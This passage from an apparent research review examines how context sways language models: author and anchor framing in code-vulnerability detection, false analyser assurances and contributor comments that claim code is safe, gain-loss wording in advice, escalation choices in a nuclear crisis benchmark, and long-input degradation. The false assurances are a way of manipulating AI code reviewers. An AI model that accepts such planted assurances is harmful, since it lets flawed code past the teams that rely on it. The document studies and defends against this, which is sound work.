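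The first variant described the code's author as either a principal security engineer who had worked at Project Zero, Google's vulnerability research team, or a newly hired junior developer. The second described the author as either a long-time contributor known for making the program faster or a first-time contributor whose earlier work elsewhere had been rejected as inefficient.

Two pairs of prompts varied the wording of the task. One pair included a consequence, either the reassuring one that correctly identifying safe code "keeps the development pipeline running smoothly" or the alarming one that missing vulnerable code "can result in a security breach". The other pair changed the request itself, from "verify that the code follows secure coding guidelines" to "identify potential violations of secure coding guidelines".

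The anchor was either an explicit verdict from an automated analysis, SAFE or VULNERABLE, or a milder statement that the code had or had not passed its security checks.

The table gives the recall gap on the C and C++ functions, meaning recall under the alarming version minus recall under the reassuring one, in percentage points. An asterisk marks a gap that was not statistically significant.

| Model | Author, security | Author, efficiency | Task, consequence | Task, guidelines | Anchor, explicit | Anchor, mild |
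|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 | 13 | 21 | 36 | 15 | 9 | 10 |
| Llama 3.3 | 18 | 46 | 35 | 30 | 41 | 20 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 17 | 17 | 20 | 22 | 25 | 17 |
| Qwen3 Coder | 22 | 11 | 26 | 30 | 28 | 10 |
| Mistral Small 3 | 24 | 26 | 30 | 26 | −9 | 22 |
| GPT-5.2 | −4 | 1* | 21 | 11 | −9 | 0* |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −1* | 0* | 14 | 17 | 28 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4 | 0* | 20 | 6 | 4 | 8 |

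Only the change in the task's wording affected every model in the same direction. The description of the programmer's record had a large effect on the five open models and little on the three commercial ones. Llama 3.3 flagged 85 per cent of the vulnerable functions when they were attributed to an inefficient newcomer and 39 per cent when they were attributed to a productive veteran, although neither description mentioned security.

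Some models moved away from the anchor's label. GPT-5.2 flagged 81 per cent of the vulnerable functions after reading that an analysis had marked them VULNERABLE, against 90 per cent with no anchor. Mistral did the same with the explicit anchor but not with the mild one. GPT-5.2's four-point reversal for the security engineer is much less certain. When Shahriar and colleagues repeated the experiment three times on a subset of 360 functions, for every model except Gemini, that gap was no longer distinguishable from zero. Recall varied between runs with a standard deviation of about 3 points, so the gaps of 20 points or more are far too large to be random variation.

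The context can have an effect even when the gap is small. Claude's verdicts changed in both directions between the two security-related authors, and the changes largely cancelled out. Naming either author also raised Claude's recall from 73 per cent, when the prompt named nobody, to about 83 per cent, an increase that a comparison of only the two authors would not show.

The abstract gives average effects of 33.2 per cent for task wording, 23.5 per cent for anchors and 18.4 per cent for authors. These figures are relative, with each recall gap divided by the model's recall under a neutral prompt. A 20-point gap therefore counts as 61 per cent for DeepSeek, which flagged a third of the vulnerable functions under that prompt, and as 22 per cent for Gemini, which flagged 92 per cent. Shahriar and colleagues acknowledge this dependence on neutral-prompt recall, which makes the relative figures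 a poor basis for choosing between models.

### What counts as a framing error here

In both task pairs, the two versions differ in meaning. Shahriar and colleagues concede this for the guidelines pair, because checking compliance and looking for violations are different tasks. The versions in the consequence pair also state different facts, although Shahriar and colleagues present them as logically equivalent. One describes the consequences of a false alarm, and the other describes the consequences of a missed flaw. Either fact can be a good reason to move the cut-off.

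The sentence about a smooth pipeline lowered recall by 25 points on average compared with the neutral prompt, while the warning about a breach left it almost unchanged. Shahriar and colleagues suggest that models already associate code review with preventing breaches, so the warning adds little, whereas avoiding delays is a new consideration. A team that adds a remark about false alarms to its instructions could therefore lose a large share of its detections without intending to. In the guidelines pair, asking for violations raised recall by 16 points and asking about compliance lowered it by 4, so most of the gap came from the alarming wording.

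Anchors and author information are added context. The prompts gave no error rates for the automated analysis, so nobody can calculate how far its verdict should have moved the models. False positives rose almost as much as recall, and Shahriar and colleagues argue that the models therefore misused the context. They reason that if a warning merely prompted closer inspection, the model would find more real flaws but nothing in the fixed functions, so false positives should not rise.

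This argument works only if a reviewer can tell the two kinds of function apart by inspecting them, since otherwise the reviewer should heed a reliable tool's warning about either. The efficiency record is the better evidence of a mistake, because it has so little bearing on whether a particular function has a security flaw.

Context affected verdicts more for flaws that a reader can find only by following values through the program than for flaws with a recognisable surface pattern. The author effect averaged 17 points for the first kind and 9 for the second. Shahriar and colleagues suspect that the harder cases lie closer to the model's cut-off, where a small influence can change the verdict. The difference almost disappeared for the sentence about the smooth pipeline, which suppressed detection of both kinds.

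### Recall and false positives move together

The main finding comes from the 435 pairs, because the Java and Python sets contain only vulnerable code and so cannot be used to measure false positives. The researchers plotted the change in the false positive rate against the change in recall for all 48 combinations of model and prompt variant. The points lie close to a straight line with a slope of 0.994, so a change of context that raised recall by 10 points typically raised the false positive rate by about 10 points. Shahriar and colleagues compare the context to a volume knob that makes a model more or less willing to answer "vulnerable" without making it better at finding flaws, which this report calls a threshold shift.

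The table below shows the share of functions flagged under the neutral prompt and after the sentence about the smooth pipeline. The last column gives the distance between the flawed and fixed functions under the neutral prompt, calculated from the published figures as z(recall) − z(false positive rate). For comparison, the better detector in the first section's invented example had a distance of 2.12.

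| Model | Neutral: vulnerable flagged | Neutral: fixed flagged | Smooth pipeline: vulnerable flagged | Smooth pipeline: fixed flagged | Neutral distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 | 91% | 91% | 54% | 57% | 0.03 |
| Llama 3.3 | 52% | 49% | 11% | 7% | 0.07 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 33% | 28% | 21% | 17% | 0.14 |
| Qwen3 Coder | 39% | 38% | 17% | 12% | 0.03 |
| Mistral Small 3 | 82% | 83% | 51% | 43% | −0.06 |
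| GPT-5.2 | 90% | 86% | 69% | 67% | 0.21 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73% | 63% | 53% | 49% | 0.27 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% | 80% | 74% | 67% | 0.54 |

The models barely separated vulnerable code from fixed code. Guessing on a balanced set gives a precision of 50 per cent, and the models' precision stayed between 49 and 55 per cent in most conditions. Llama 4 flagged 91 per cent of the vulnerable functions and 91 per cent of the fixed ones, so its high recall is no evidence that it found the flaws.

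This lack of skill is enough to produce the slope. If a model cannot tell the two groups apart, it flags the same share of both in every condition, so the two shares change by the same amount. A skilled detector would behave differently, even if the context only moved its cut-off. For example, a detector with a distance of 3 and a cut-off halfway between the curves has 93 per cent recall and 7 per cent false positives. Raising the cut-off by half a unit lowers recall by 9 points and false positives by 4. For a detector without skill that starts by flagging half of everything, the same shift lowers both by 19 points.

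The slope of 0.994 is therefore what one would expect from a threshold shift in unskilled detectors, but it doesn't show how context affects skilled ones. Skilled detectors might lose fewer detections, as in this calculation, or context might interfere with the reasoning that makes them skilled. The eight models had too little skill on this benchmark for a loss of skill to be visible.

A threshold shift doesn't explain every result either. When asked to verify that code follows secure coding guidelines, Mistral flagged 81 per cent of the fixed functions but only 66 per cent of the vulnerable ones. With neutral wording, it had flagged both groups at almost the same rate, and shifting the threshold cannot produce a 15-point gap in the wrong direction. Llama 4 showed a smaller gap in the same direction. The models may have judged compliance with the guidelines, which a fixed function can still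 violate, but the published results don't establish this.

The test was probably harder than the task is in practice, because the fixed functions closely resemble the vulnerable ones and some may contain other, unrepaired flaws. Those flaws would make some of the apparent false positives correct. GPT-5.2's false positive rate of 86 per cent on this set therefore does not mean that it flags 86 per cent of ordinary functions.

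The output format also left little room for analysis. The prompt told the models not to write out their thinking, to put the verdict before the explanation, and to keep the explanation to ten words. An explanation written after the verdict cannot influence it, so any careful analysis would have to happen in a hidden reasoning step. Shahriar and colleagues acknowledge that the ten-word cap may have constrained the models' reasoning.

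GPT-5.2 missed nine vulnerable functions both under the neutral prompt and when they were attributed to a junior developer, but flagged them when they were attributed to the security engineer. Its explanations named the real flaw in two, were partly right in two and were clearly wrong in five. In one function, the actual flaw was a check that an attacker could trigger to crash the program, but the model reported a dangling pointer that did not exist. All nine still count as detections in the recall figure. Nine cases from one model are a small sample, but they show why a tester should read the stated reason as well as the verdict.

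### Notes that a model can check

An anchor such as "marked SAFE" contains no specific claim that a model can check in the code. Real analysers often report something more specific, for example that line 11 checks an index before the program uses it. *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, October 2026) tested claims of this kind on 916 pairs of vulnerable and fixed C and C++ functions, most with at most 150 lines. The study covers eleven model configurations from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Zhipu AI and Moonshot AI, but none from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The models had to reason step by step and cite line numbers before giving a verdict.

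Liu and Gao wrote their own static analyser so they would know which notes were true. For each risky operation, such as reading from an array, it lists the conditions that hold on every path to that operation and the protections the function does not guarantee. The main set of 187 pairs had six conditions.

| Notes shown to the model | Functions tested |
|---|---|
| None | 374 |
| All of the analyser's notes, true | 374 |
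| True notes about the operations that the repair affected | 189 |
| True notes about other operations | 183 |
| False assurance that the missing check exists | 83, all vulnerable |
| False alarm that an existing check is missing | 97, all fixed |

Developers fixed one function in gpac, a multimedia project, by adding a check that an index is not negative. A true note on the vulnerable version says that this check is missing. A false assurance says that the check exists and cites a line that contains only a return statement, so anyone who reads that line can see that the note is wrong.

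Accurate notes from the analyser hardly helped. Giving the two smaller DeepSeek configurations all of its findings raised accuracy by 2 points, with a confidence interval from about −3 to +7. When the notes covered only the operations that mattered, accuracy rose by 6 points for one configuration and 4 for the other, but neither gain was statistically significant.

False assurances did more harm. Liu and Gao compared each false note with a true note about the same operation, so that the presence of a note could not explain the difference. Detection of vulnerable functions fell from 75 to 64 per cent for DeepSeek's chat model, by 19 points for both GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, by 14 for Qwen3.7 Flash and by 13 for Qwen3.7 Max. The larger DeepSeek V4 Pro fell from 97 to 83 per cent, but on only 29 functions, too few to rule out chance. On this set, the false notes did not mislead DeepSeek Flash with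 reasoning or Qwen Plus, which both flagged nearly nine in ten of the vulnerable functions with either kind of note.

False alarms did not significantly lower accuracy for any of the eleven configurations. The DeepSeek chat model cleared 67 per cent of the fixed functions with true notes and 79 per cent with false alarms. Its written answers suggest a reason, since it disputed the note in 80 per cent of its answers to false alarms but in only 28 per cent of its answers to false assurances. The models typically responded to an alarm by examining the cited operation, finding the check and dismissing the warning, whereas after an assurance they more often repeated the claim as fact.

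Another possible explanation is that false assurances are harder to refute than false alarms. To refute an alarm, a model only has to find a check that exists, while to refute an assurance it has to establish that a check is absent. Liu and Gao tested this by asking the DeepSeek chat model to verify each claim separately. It refuted 76 per cent of the false assurances and 79 per cent of the false alarms, so it could recognise most false assurances when asked to check them. The gap was larger when they counted whole functions. The model refuted every false claim in 48 of the 57 fixed functions but in only 36 of the 57 vulnerable ones, so difficulty may explain part of the result.

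The average loss in detection depends on how often an analyser wrongly reports that a vulnerable function is safe. If it does so for one vulnerable function in twenty, a loss of 19 points on those functions lowers overall detection by about 1 point. But these are the functions the analyser has already missed, where a second opinion would be most valuable.

### Threshold shift or selective trust

Shahriar and colleagues conclude that context makes a model more or less willing to flag code in general. Liu and Gao conclude that models trust some claims and check others. They compare the two explanations with a measure of how far false notes move verdicts towards what the notes claim:

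assurance shift = P(safe | false assurance) − P(safe | true notes), for vulnerable functions

alarm shift = P(vulnerable | false alarm) − P(vulnerable | true notes), for fixed functions

asymmetry = assurance shift − alarm shift

A hypothetical model that cannot recognise flaws but reacts to the tone of the notes might flag 70 per cent of functions after alarming notes and 50 per cent after reassuring ones. On a vulnerable function, replacing a true warning with a false assurance lowers the flagging rate from 70 to 50 per cent, an assurance shift of 0.20. On a fixed function, replacing a true assurance with a false alarm raises it from 50 to 70 per cent, an alarm shift of 0.20. The two shifts are equal, so the asymmetry is zero. If the model had some skill, the shifts could differ in size, but both would still be positive.

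Liu and Gao also tested seven models that they had not used to develop the measure. The assurance shift averaged +0.11 and the alarm shift −0.06. The mean asymmetry was 0.16, with a confidence interval from 0.10 to 0.24, and six of the seven models showed it. The exception, Kimi K2.6, flagged nearly everything, and neither kind of false note changed its answers much. Liu and Gao wrote down their hypothesis and planned analysis before running these models, but no outside party recorded the date.

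The negative alarm shift is the clearest evidence against a uniform threshold shift. If alarms only lowered the threshold, the models would have flagged more of the fixed functions, but on average they flagged fewer. If alarms and assurances had differed only in the size of their effects, the evidence would be weaker, since assurances might just affect the models more strongly.

However, the result does not prove that the models check alarms well. Liu and Gao showed false alarms only with fixed functions, where dismissing the alarm is always right, so a model that dismissed every alarm would also do well. In the study by Shahriar and colleagues, the VULNERABLE anchor made GPT-5.2 less likely to flag code, whether or not it was vulnerable. Its false positive rate fell from 86 to 78 per cent, and its recall fell from 90 to 81 per cent. A test with fixed functions alone would have shown only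 the first change, which looks like an improvement.

The evidence is mixed on whether the DeepSeek chat model checks warnings carefully or is generally biased against them. When Liu and Gao asked it to verify claims directly, it wrongly refuted 45 per cent of the true warnings but only 2 per cent of the true assurances, which suggests a general bias. However, it detected vulnerable functions no less often with true notes about the relevant operations than with no notes. To distinguish careful checking from general bias, a study would have to give the model warnings about equally specific operations in both flawed and sound code, and count how often it dismisses the true ones.

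The two studies may also describe different situations. A model has no way to check a bare verdict, so it can only ignore it or let it influence the answer. It can compare a claim about a particular line with the code, especially when the prompt asks for step-by-step reasoning. Liu and Gao take a similar view of the earlier result, but neither study gave the same models both kinds of note, and the two studies allowed different amounts of reasoning. The evidence so far suggests that vague context shifts the threshold of weak detectors, and that the models from four Chinese vendors trust specific assurances selectively.

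### Getting models to check assurances

Liu and Gao tried eight ways of making the DeepSeek chat model check what the notes said. The first attempts changed only the presentation. Rewriting each assurance as a claim to verify raised accuracy under false assurances from 64 to 82 per cent on 83 functions, by far the best early result. This did not replicate on new functions, where accuracy rose only from 38 to 45 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

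The researchers had picked the best of four presentations using the same functions they measured it on, which tends to favour a method that did well partly by luck. False assurances also did less harm on the new functions, so there was less to recover. After this failure, they developed further methods on one set of functions and tested the chosen method once on a different set.

Several other methods helped little. Telling the model to quote the code before relying on a note added 11 points, but the gain was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of methods tried. Printing the cited source line next to the note had no effect, even though the line contradicted the note. Removing all assurances didn't restore detection either, and it lowered recall by 10 points when the notes were true. In a later method, the model gave a verdict without the notes and then reconsidered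 with them. This was the only method that made true notes measurably useful, but it added just 5 points under false assurances.

The method that worked checks the claims and judges the code in separate calls. In the first, the model compares each claim with the code and marks it as confirmed, refuted or unclear. In the second, it judges the function and sees the refuted claims in a separate list, labelled as contradicted by the code. In a test on 300 new pairs, with the hypothesis fixed in advance, this raised the DeepSeek chat model's accuracy under false assurances from 54 to 66 per cent. The model corrected its judgement on 23 functions and got 6 wrong that it had previously judged correctly. Accuracy with true notes did not change.

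Part of that 12-point gain probably comes from something other than removing misplaced trust, because false assurances had lowered the model's score on the same test set by only about 6 points compared with true notes. The model also learns where a check is missing when it is told that the code contradicts a claimed check, and in these functions the missing check is the flaw. This would explain why, on the development set, listing the refuted claims gained 13 points while silently removing them gained 6. A team whose analyser rarely makes false claims should expect less benefit but would still pay for a second call on every function.

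The method has worked clearly for only one model. For another, Alibaba's Qwen Plus, detection rose from 78 to 84 per cent under false assurances and fell by 5 points with true notes, but neither change was significant. False assurances had not appeared to affect Qwen Plus on the main set, but they lowered its detection by 11 points on the test set, so a single sample of functions is evidently not enough to call a model resistant.

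### Comments and descriptions from contributors

Comments and descriptions come from whoever wrote the code, whereas analyser output comes from a tool the team has chosen. Liu and Gao cite a study by Thornton (2026), who found that misleading comments inside code had no significant effect on frontier models in a benchmark of 100 samples. This contrasts with the larger effects of authors and anchors, although a benchmark of that size could miss a shift of a few points. Liu and Gao also cite Wu and Nita-Rotaru (2026), who misled detectors with comments that falsely claimed the code was safe. Thornton's null result therefore applies to the comments and models tested, and a team cannot assume that comments in general are harmless.

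Direct statements in the prompt can have much larger effects. *When AI Agrees Too Much* (Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos et al., 2026) reports that telling six models that code was free of a named flaw cut detection by 7 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and by 94 points for GPT-4o-mini, with the other models in between. Outside contributors could exploit this, but withholding their descriptions and comments from the reviewing model restored detection in all the affected cases.

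Withholding a change's description can deprive the model of useful information, because the description may explain what the change is meant to do, and the code alone doesn't always reveal that. Shahriar and colleagues propose that the model first judge the security of the code without the contributor's description, then use the description only to check whether the code does what its author intended. They have not yet tested this. The author's name and the branch name add little to either judgement, so a team can leave them out of both.

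## Gain and loss wording, and nuclear crisis scenarios

Most of the security studies so far changed more than the wording. Two studies from late 2026 come closer to changing only the wording, by stating the same probabilities or outcomes as either gains or losses. The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark instead adds sentences about the stakes of a crisis, which makes its results harder to judge.

### One probability, stated two ways

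Zhang, Cui and colleagues (*Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, October 2026) asked seven models for advice on 240 invented decisions about health, money, education and careers, and legal or consumer rights. In one, the user is thinking of investing $8,000 of their $20,000 savings in a friend's startup. The gain version gives a 60 per cent chance that the investment will lead to a positive financial outcome, and the loss version gives a 40 per cent chance that it will not. Each decision appeared with four chances of success, from 20 to 80 per cent. The models saw one version at a time and answered "yes", "no" or "uncertain".

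The two wordings are almost strictly equivalent. Anyone who knows one probability can work out the other, and two annotators checked every scenario for unintended differences. However, people often mention the outcome that is on their mind, so a model could take a user's mention of failure as a sign of reluctance. That is a weak reason to change the advice when the user also gives the exact probability.

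The recommendation changed category in 32.4 per cent of 6,644 comparisons, but it reversed between "yes" and "no" in only 0.6 per cent. Almost all the other changes made the advice less favourable under loss wording. In 1,301 comparisons the answer went from "uncertain" to "no", and in 681 from "yes" to "uncertain". Only 129 changes involving "uncertain" went the other way, whereas random variation would have produced roughly equal numbers in both directions.

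| Model | Category changed | Reversed between yes and no |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 63.3% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5 | 33.4% | 1.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 32.6% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 29.2% | 0.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 23.4% | 0.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.8% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 21.6% | 0.1% |

Zhang and colleagues also measured how often answers change when the wording stays the same, a baseline that several of the security studies lack. They rewrote 32 of the scenarios in conversational language and gave each version three times to GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Two runs with the same wording disagreed in 7.1 per cent of comparisons, and two runs with different wordings in 34.3 per cent, so random variation explains only a small part of the changes. In this smaller test Claude changed category in 32.0 per cent of cases and Gemini in 14.1 per cent, the opposite of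 their order in the table. The ranking of models evidently depends on the scenarios and phrasing a tester chooses.

The effect of loss wording also depended on the chance of success. The models rated the risk of each action from 1 to 5. Loss wording raised the rating by 0.54 points on average when the chance of success was 20 per cent, but by only 0.11 when it was 80 per cent. Testing only at a high chance of success would have missed most of this effect.

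The researchers tried two remedies on the conversational prompts. Telling the model to work out both probabilities and disregard the phrasing reduced category changes from 34.2 to 22.8 per cent. Replacing the user's statement with a sentence that gives both probabilities reduced them to 6.7 per cent, about the same rate as in repeated runs of the same prompt. The second result was almost guaranteed, because the replacement makes the gain and loss versions identical. The remedy is still useful, since software can rewrite a stated rate before it reaches the model.

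### Lives saved, lives lost and more to read

*Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (Chandramouli and Gernand, 2026) uses the kind of choice that Tversky and Kahneman gave their students. Its four scenarios put 600 people, $600,000, 600 units of equipment or 600 hectares of forest at risk. The safe option saves a third for certain, and the gamble saves either everything or nothing. The chance of saving everything is one in three in two scenarios and somewhere between 10 and 50 per cent in the other two.

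The researchers wrote every scenario in both gain and loss wording and ran each version 30 times per condition in November 2026. All six models dated from 2024 or 2025 and answered without a reasoning step. Seven information cards covered subjects such as cost, reliability and the worst case, and the limit on how many a model could open before choosing was zero, two, three or four. The gap shown in the table is the share of safe choices under gain wording minus the share under loss wording, in percentage points.

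| Model | No cards | 2 cards | 3 cards | 4 cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 62 | 11 | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 41 | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| Qwen3 235B | 69 | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27 | 17 | 9 | 7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79 | 44 | 28 | 32 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60 | 36 | 59 | 66 |

Without cards, every model chose the safe option more often under gain wording than under loss wording, by 27 to 79 percentage points. Llama 4 Maverick chose it in 84 per cent of runs under gain wording and 5 per cent under loss wording. Adding cards usually narrowed the gap, but it stayed at 28 points or more for Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4o-mini's gap was larger with four cards than with none.

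Chandramouli and Gernand counted a gap as small only if its whole confidence interval lay within 10 points of zero. Of the 18 combinations of model and card limit, only GPT-4.1 with a four-card limit and Qwen3 with a two-card limit met that standard.

The gap may shrink even if a model is just as sensitive to wording, because the cards give it reasons to choose the safe option under either wording. A model that always chose the safe option would have a gap of zero. Most of the details the cards add count against the gamble, which takes effect later or has worse side effects. The models also tended to open the cards on reliability and the worst case, which emphasize the gamble's uncertainty.

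The cards can shrink the gap between gain and loss wording even if the wording's effect on the odds of a safe choice stays the same. Suppose loss wording divides those odds by eight. A model that chooses the safe option 90 per cent of the time under gain wording will then choose it 53 per cent of the time under loss wording, a gap of 37 points. If the cards raise the first figure to 99 per cent, the second becomes 93 per cent and the gap falls to 6 points. Something similar seems to have happened with Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose gap fell from 27 points without cards to 7 with four. Chandramouli and Gernand's regression implies that loss wording divided its odds by about eight in both cases.

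Other features of the design could also have reduced the gap. The model answered at once when there were no cards, but with cards it first had to choose which ones to read. One card describes the outcomes as saved and another as lost, so a model that opens both sees both wordings, much as it does in the sentence that gives both probabilities.

With cards, almost all of the remaining gap for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o came from the outbreak described in deaths. GPT-4.1 chose the safe option there in 66 of 90 runs, compared with at least 89 of 90 in every other scenario. Without the outbreak, its gap was at most 1 point. The gain and loss wordings were not always exactly equivalent. In the outbreak scenario, "200 people are saved for certain" leaves the fate of the other 400 unstated, while the loss version is explicit that 400 will die. The models may have reacted to that difference, to the mention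 of death, or to the resemblance to a famous textbook problem, and the experiment can't separate these explanations.

Even small rewordings that kept the same gain or loss description changed the gap. Without cards, it varied by 7 to 50 points across three phrasings, depending on the model, so a test with one phrasing can give a very misleading estimate.

The study also included 198 students at Penn State, who could open up to four cards. When they opened at most one, they chose the safe option in 69 per cent of the gain scenarios and 49 per cent of the loss scenarios. There was no clear difference when they opened more. But the students always saw the outbreak and fund scenarios first, worded as gains, and then the storm and wildfire scenarios, worded as losses, so topic or fatigue could also explain the difference. Comparing the students with the models cannot show which are more easily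 swayed by wording.

Chandramouli and Gernand note that they tested no reasoning models, and cite evidence that such models are largely insensitive to gain and loss framing. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026), the source of that evidence, compared 20 models on three pairs of gambles. Its loss version changed an 80 per cent chance of winning 5,000 into an 80 per cent chance of losing 5,000. Those are different outcomes, so the test shows how models treat gains and losses, not how they respond to different wordings of the same outcome. Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the stable reasoning models in that study, yet it changed its advice in about a third of the comparisons by Zhang and colleagues. Reasoning may reduce sensitivity to wording, but the result from Ge and colleagues is not a good reason to skip testing reasoning models for it.

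### Raising the stakes in a nuclear crisis

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, tested how eight models advise governments on nuclear policy. The team, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI, opposes using language models to make nuclear decisions but expects them to influence the analysis that leaders receive. Two specialists in international relations wrote the benchmark's 151 scenarios, 76 of which concern escalation. In one escalation scenario, an enemy's conventional strikes have destroyed half a country's nuclear arsenal.

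For each escalation scenario, the model recommended one of five actions: not escalating, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, or using nuclear force. Jensen and colleagues had the model advise each of nine nuclear-armed states, shuffled the options, and ran every prompt five times.

Each prompt came in three versions. The baseline had no additions. The other two said that the situation threatened the state's survival, then raised either a strategic (high-yield) or a tactical (low-yield) nuclear strike as a possible response. The table shows how often each model recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use. An asterisk marks a significant difference from the baseline after correction for the number of tests.

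| Model | Baseline | Survival and strategic strike | Survival and tactical strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9.56% | 10.65% | 9.37% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 15.75% | 24.01%* | 21.20%* |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 7.90% | 9.59% | 7.49% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 13.24% | 13.20% | 13.22% |
| GLM-4.7 | 20.85% | 24.95%* | 22.80% |
| GPT-5.2 | 12.82% | 17.01%* | 15.47% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.27% | 9.79% | 9.01% |
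| Qwen3-235B | 14.40% | 16.59% | 15.58% |

The sentences about survival and a strategic strike raised DeepSeek's rate by 8 points, and GPT's and GLM's by about 4 each. Claude's rise of 1.1 points was not significant. Its confidence interval runs from about 0 to 2.3 points, so a small effect is possible, but one as large as DeepSeek's is very unlikely. Most of these answers were threats, and every model recommended actual nuclear use in less than 2 per cent of escalation responses.

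The added sentences change the scenario's meaning as well as its wording. A threat to a state's survival raises the stakes, and an adviser who believes it may reasonably recommend stronger measures, just as a code reviewer may flag more functions when a missed flaw would do more harm. Jensen and colleagues deliberately chose sentences that could plausibly affect the decision. A rate that barely changes, like Gemini's, is therefore not necessarily better, since it could mean that the model is robust to pressure or that it fails to account for relevant information.

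The sentence about a nuclear strike is a weaker reason to change the advice than the survival sentence, because nuclear use was already among the options. But the survival sentence never appeared without the strike sentence, so it is impossible to tell how much each contributed to the increase. The survival sentence appeared with both kinds of strike, so those can be compared. Only DeepSeek and ERNIE recommended nuclear options significantly more often when the sentence mentioned a strategic strike than when it mentioned the other kind.

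Changing the country affected the answers more than the added sentences did. Across all models, the rate of nuclear recommendations was 31.1 per cent when the adviser served North Korea and 9.6 per cent when it served the United States. This difference too may be partly legitimate, because countries have different nuclear doctrines.

All five runs gave the same answer for only 43 per cent of escalation prompts, ranging from 25 per cent for DeepSeek to 72 per cent for Gemini. DeepSeek recommended a nuclear option in some runs but not others for 42 per cent of its prompts. Its 8-point rise is still unlikely to be due to chance, because it is an average over thousands of prompts.

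The fixed list of options also shaped the results. When the researchers added "None of the above" to a small sample of prompts, models chose it in 12 of 64 escalation responses and in 14 of 24 arms-control responses, where they proposed conditional cooperation instead. A model that must choose from a list can appear to favour an option it would not otherwise recommend.

### Inconsistency without a correct answer

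These experiments measure consistency, because many of their questions have no correct answer. Choosing between gambles is a matter of preference, and whether to invest in a friend's startup depends on how much the money matters to the user, which the prompt doesn't include. Experts disagree about nuclear crises, and Jensen and colleagues collected no expert answers for comparison.

The 32.4 per cent flip rate that Zhang and colleagues found therefore measures only how often the advice changed. Unlike the flip rate for yes-or-no verdicts on code, it does not set a minimum on the error rate.

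The gaps may not be the same size in security decisions either. The options in the gambles are evenly balanced or nearly so, whereas a competent reviewer has a strong reason to choose one answer when a function is obviously missing a check. Flaws that are hard to trace are more likely to resemble the gambles, and Shahriar and colleagues found larger effects of context for those flaws.

Decisions about how to respond to an attack most closely match the gambles in the two gain-loss studies, though neither study included a security question. Suppose ransomware is spreading through 600 laptops. Shutting down the network now would save 200 for certain, while waiting for a repair tool offers a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and otherwise saves none. This choice has the same structure as the studies' gambles. A team that asks a model for advice should state that a shutdown would save 200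 laptops and lose 400, so that the recommendation does not depend on which number the analyst mentions.

The answer format matters in security as well. About 98 per cent of the category changes that Zhang and colleagues found involved the "uncertain" category. A tool that can answer only "safe" or "vulnerable" either hides a shift from confidence to doubt or shows it as a complete reversal.

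## Longer inputs: code, threat reports and logs

Most of the experiments so far gave the model a page or two to read. Security teams also give models whole source files, long threat reports and logs with thousands of lines. A longer input can worsen the model's judgement in three ways.

- Software cuts off the decisive part. For example, a tool passes on only the first 50 lines of a function, and the flaw is on line 73.
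- The model overlooks the decisive part. One login in a day's log came from an attacker's address, but the model's summary leaves it out.
- Added material misleads the model. A report on one attack mentions a flaw that a different group exploited last year, and the model lists that flaw as part of the attack.

A larger context window prevents long inputs from being cut off. But it also lets a team add more text, and the model can overlook evidence in that text or pick up misleading details.

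### Padding a problem without changing it

Long programs are usually also harder, because more of their parts interact, so length may not be the cause of lower accuracy on them. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) separated length from difficulty by padding short problems with irrelevant text, inserted between each problem's evidence and its question. The problems included school mathematics, multiple-choice questions, short programming tasks and adding three numbers from a list of 50.

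In one example, the model was told that x1 is 100 and x2 equals x1, then asked for x3, which is x2 plus 46. It answered 146 when the problem was short. With 25,000 spaces added before the question and all the original text still in the input, it worked out that x2 was 100, but then concluded that it could not find x3 because the value of x2 was missing.

Du and colleagues also asked the models to recite the evidence and question word for word. Llama 3.1 8B did so perfectly for 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems padded to 30,000 tokens, although the padding had clearly lowered its accuracy in solving them. On the addition task, adding about 7,000 tokens of essays cut its accuracy from 96 per cent to less than half that, while its recitation score barely fell. The models recited and solved the problems in separate runs, so the recitations show that a model could find the evidence when told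 to, but they don't show whether it used the evidence when solving the problem.

The three commercial models mostly lost less. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after the researchers inserted 30,000 spaces.

| Model | School mathematics | Multiple-choice questions | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −7.0 | −1.0 | −3.1 |
| Claude 3.5 | −6.0 | −67.6 | −4.8 |
| Gemini | +6.2 | −3.9 | −1.8 |

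Claude's accuracy on the multiple-choice questions fell to about 15 per cent. Guessing among four options would give 25 per cent, so many of its answers probably did not choose any of the options.

The kind of padding also matters. Du and colleagues found that accuracy fell even when they masked the padding so that the model could attend only to the evidence and the question. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) reproduces this result but disputes that it measures the effect of length. In a 32,000-token retrieval test, masked padding lowered accuracy by 46 points, while the same padding had no effect when left visible. Masking leaves a long gap in the position numbering, which never occurs in training.

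Spaces are also unusual input. On multiple-choice questions padded to 4,096 tokens, the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 57.5 per cent with ordinary visible filler and 36.0 per cent with spaces, compared with 59.1 per cent without padding. Length can therefore lower accuracy even when the problem is no harder, but a test that pads with spaces may greatly overstate the harm from ordinary text. These figures come from small open models and older commercial ones, so they don't show how much accuracy the strongest models of late 2026 lose on longer inputs.

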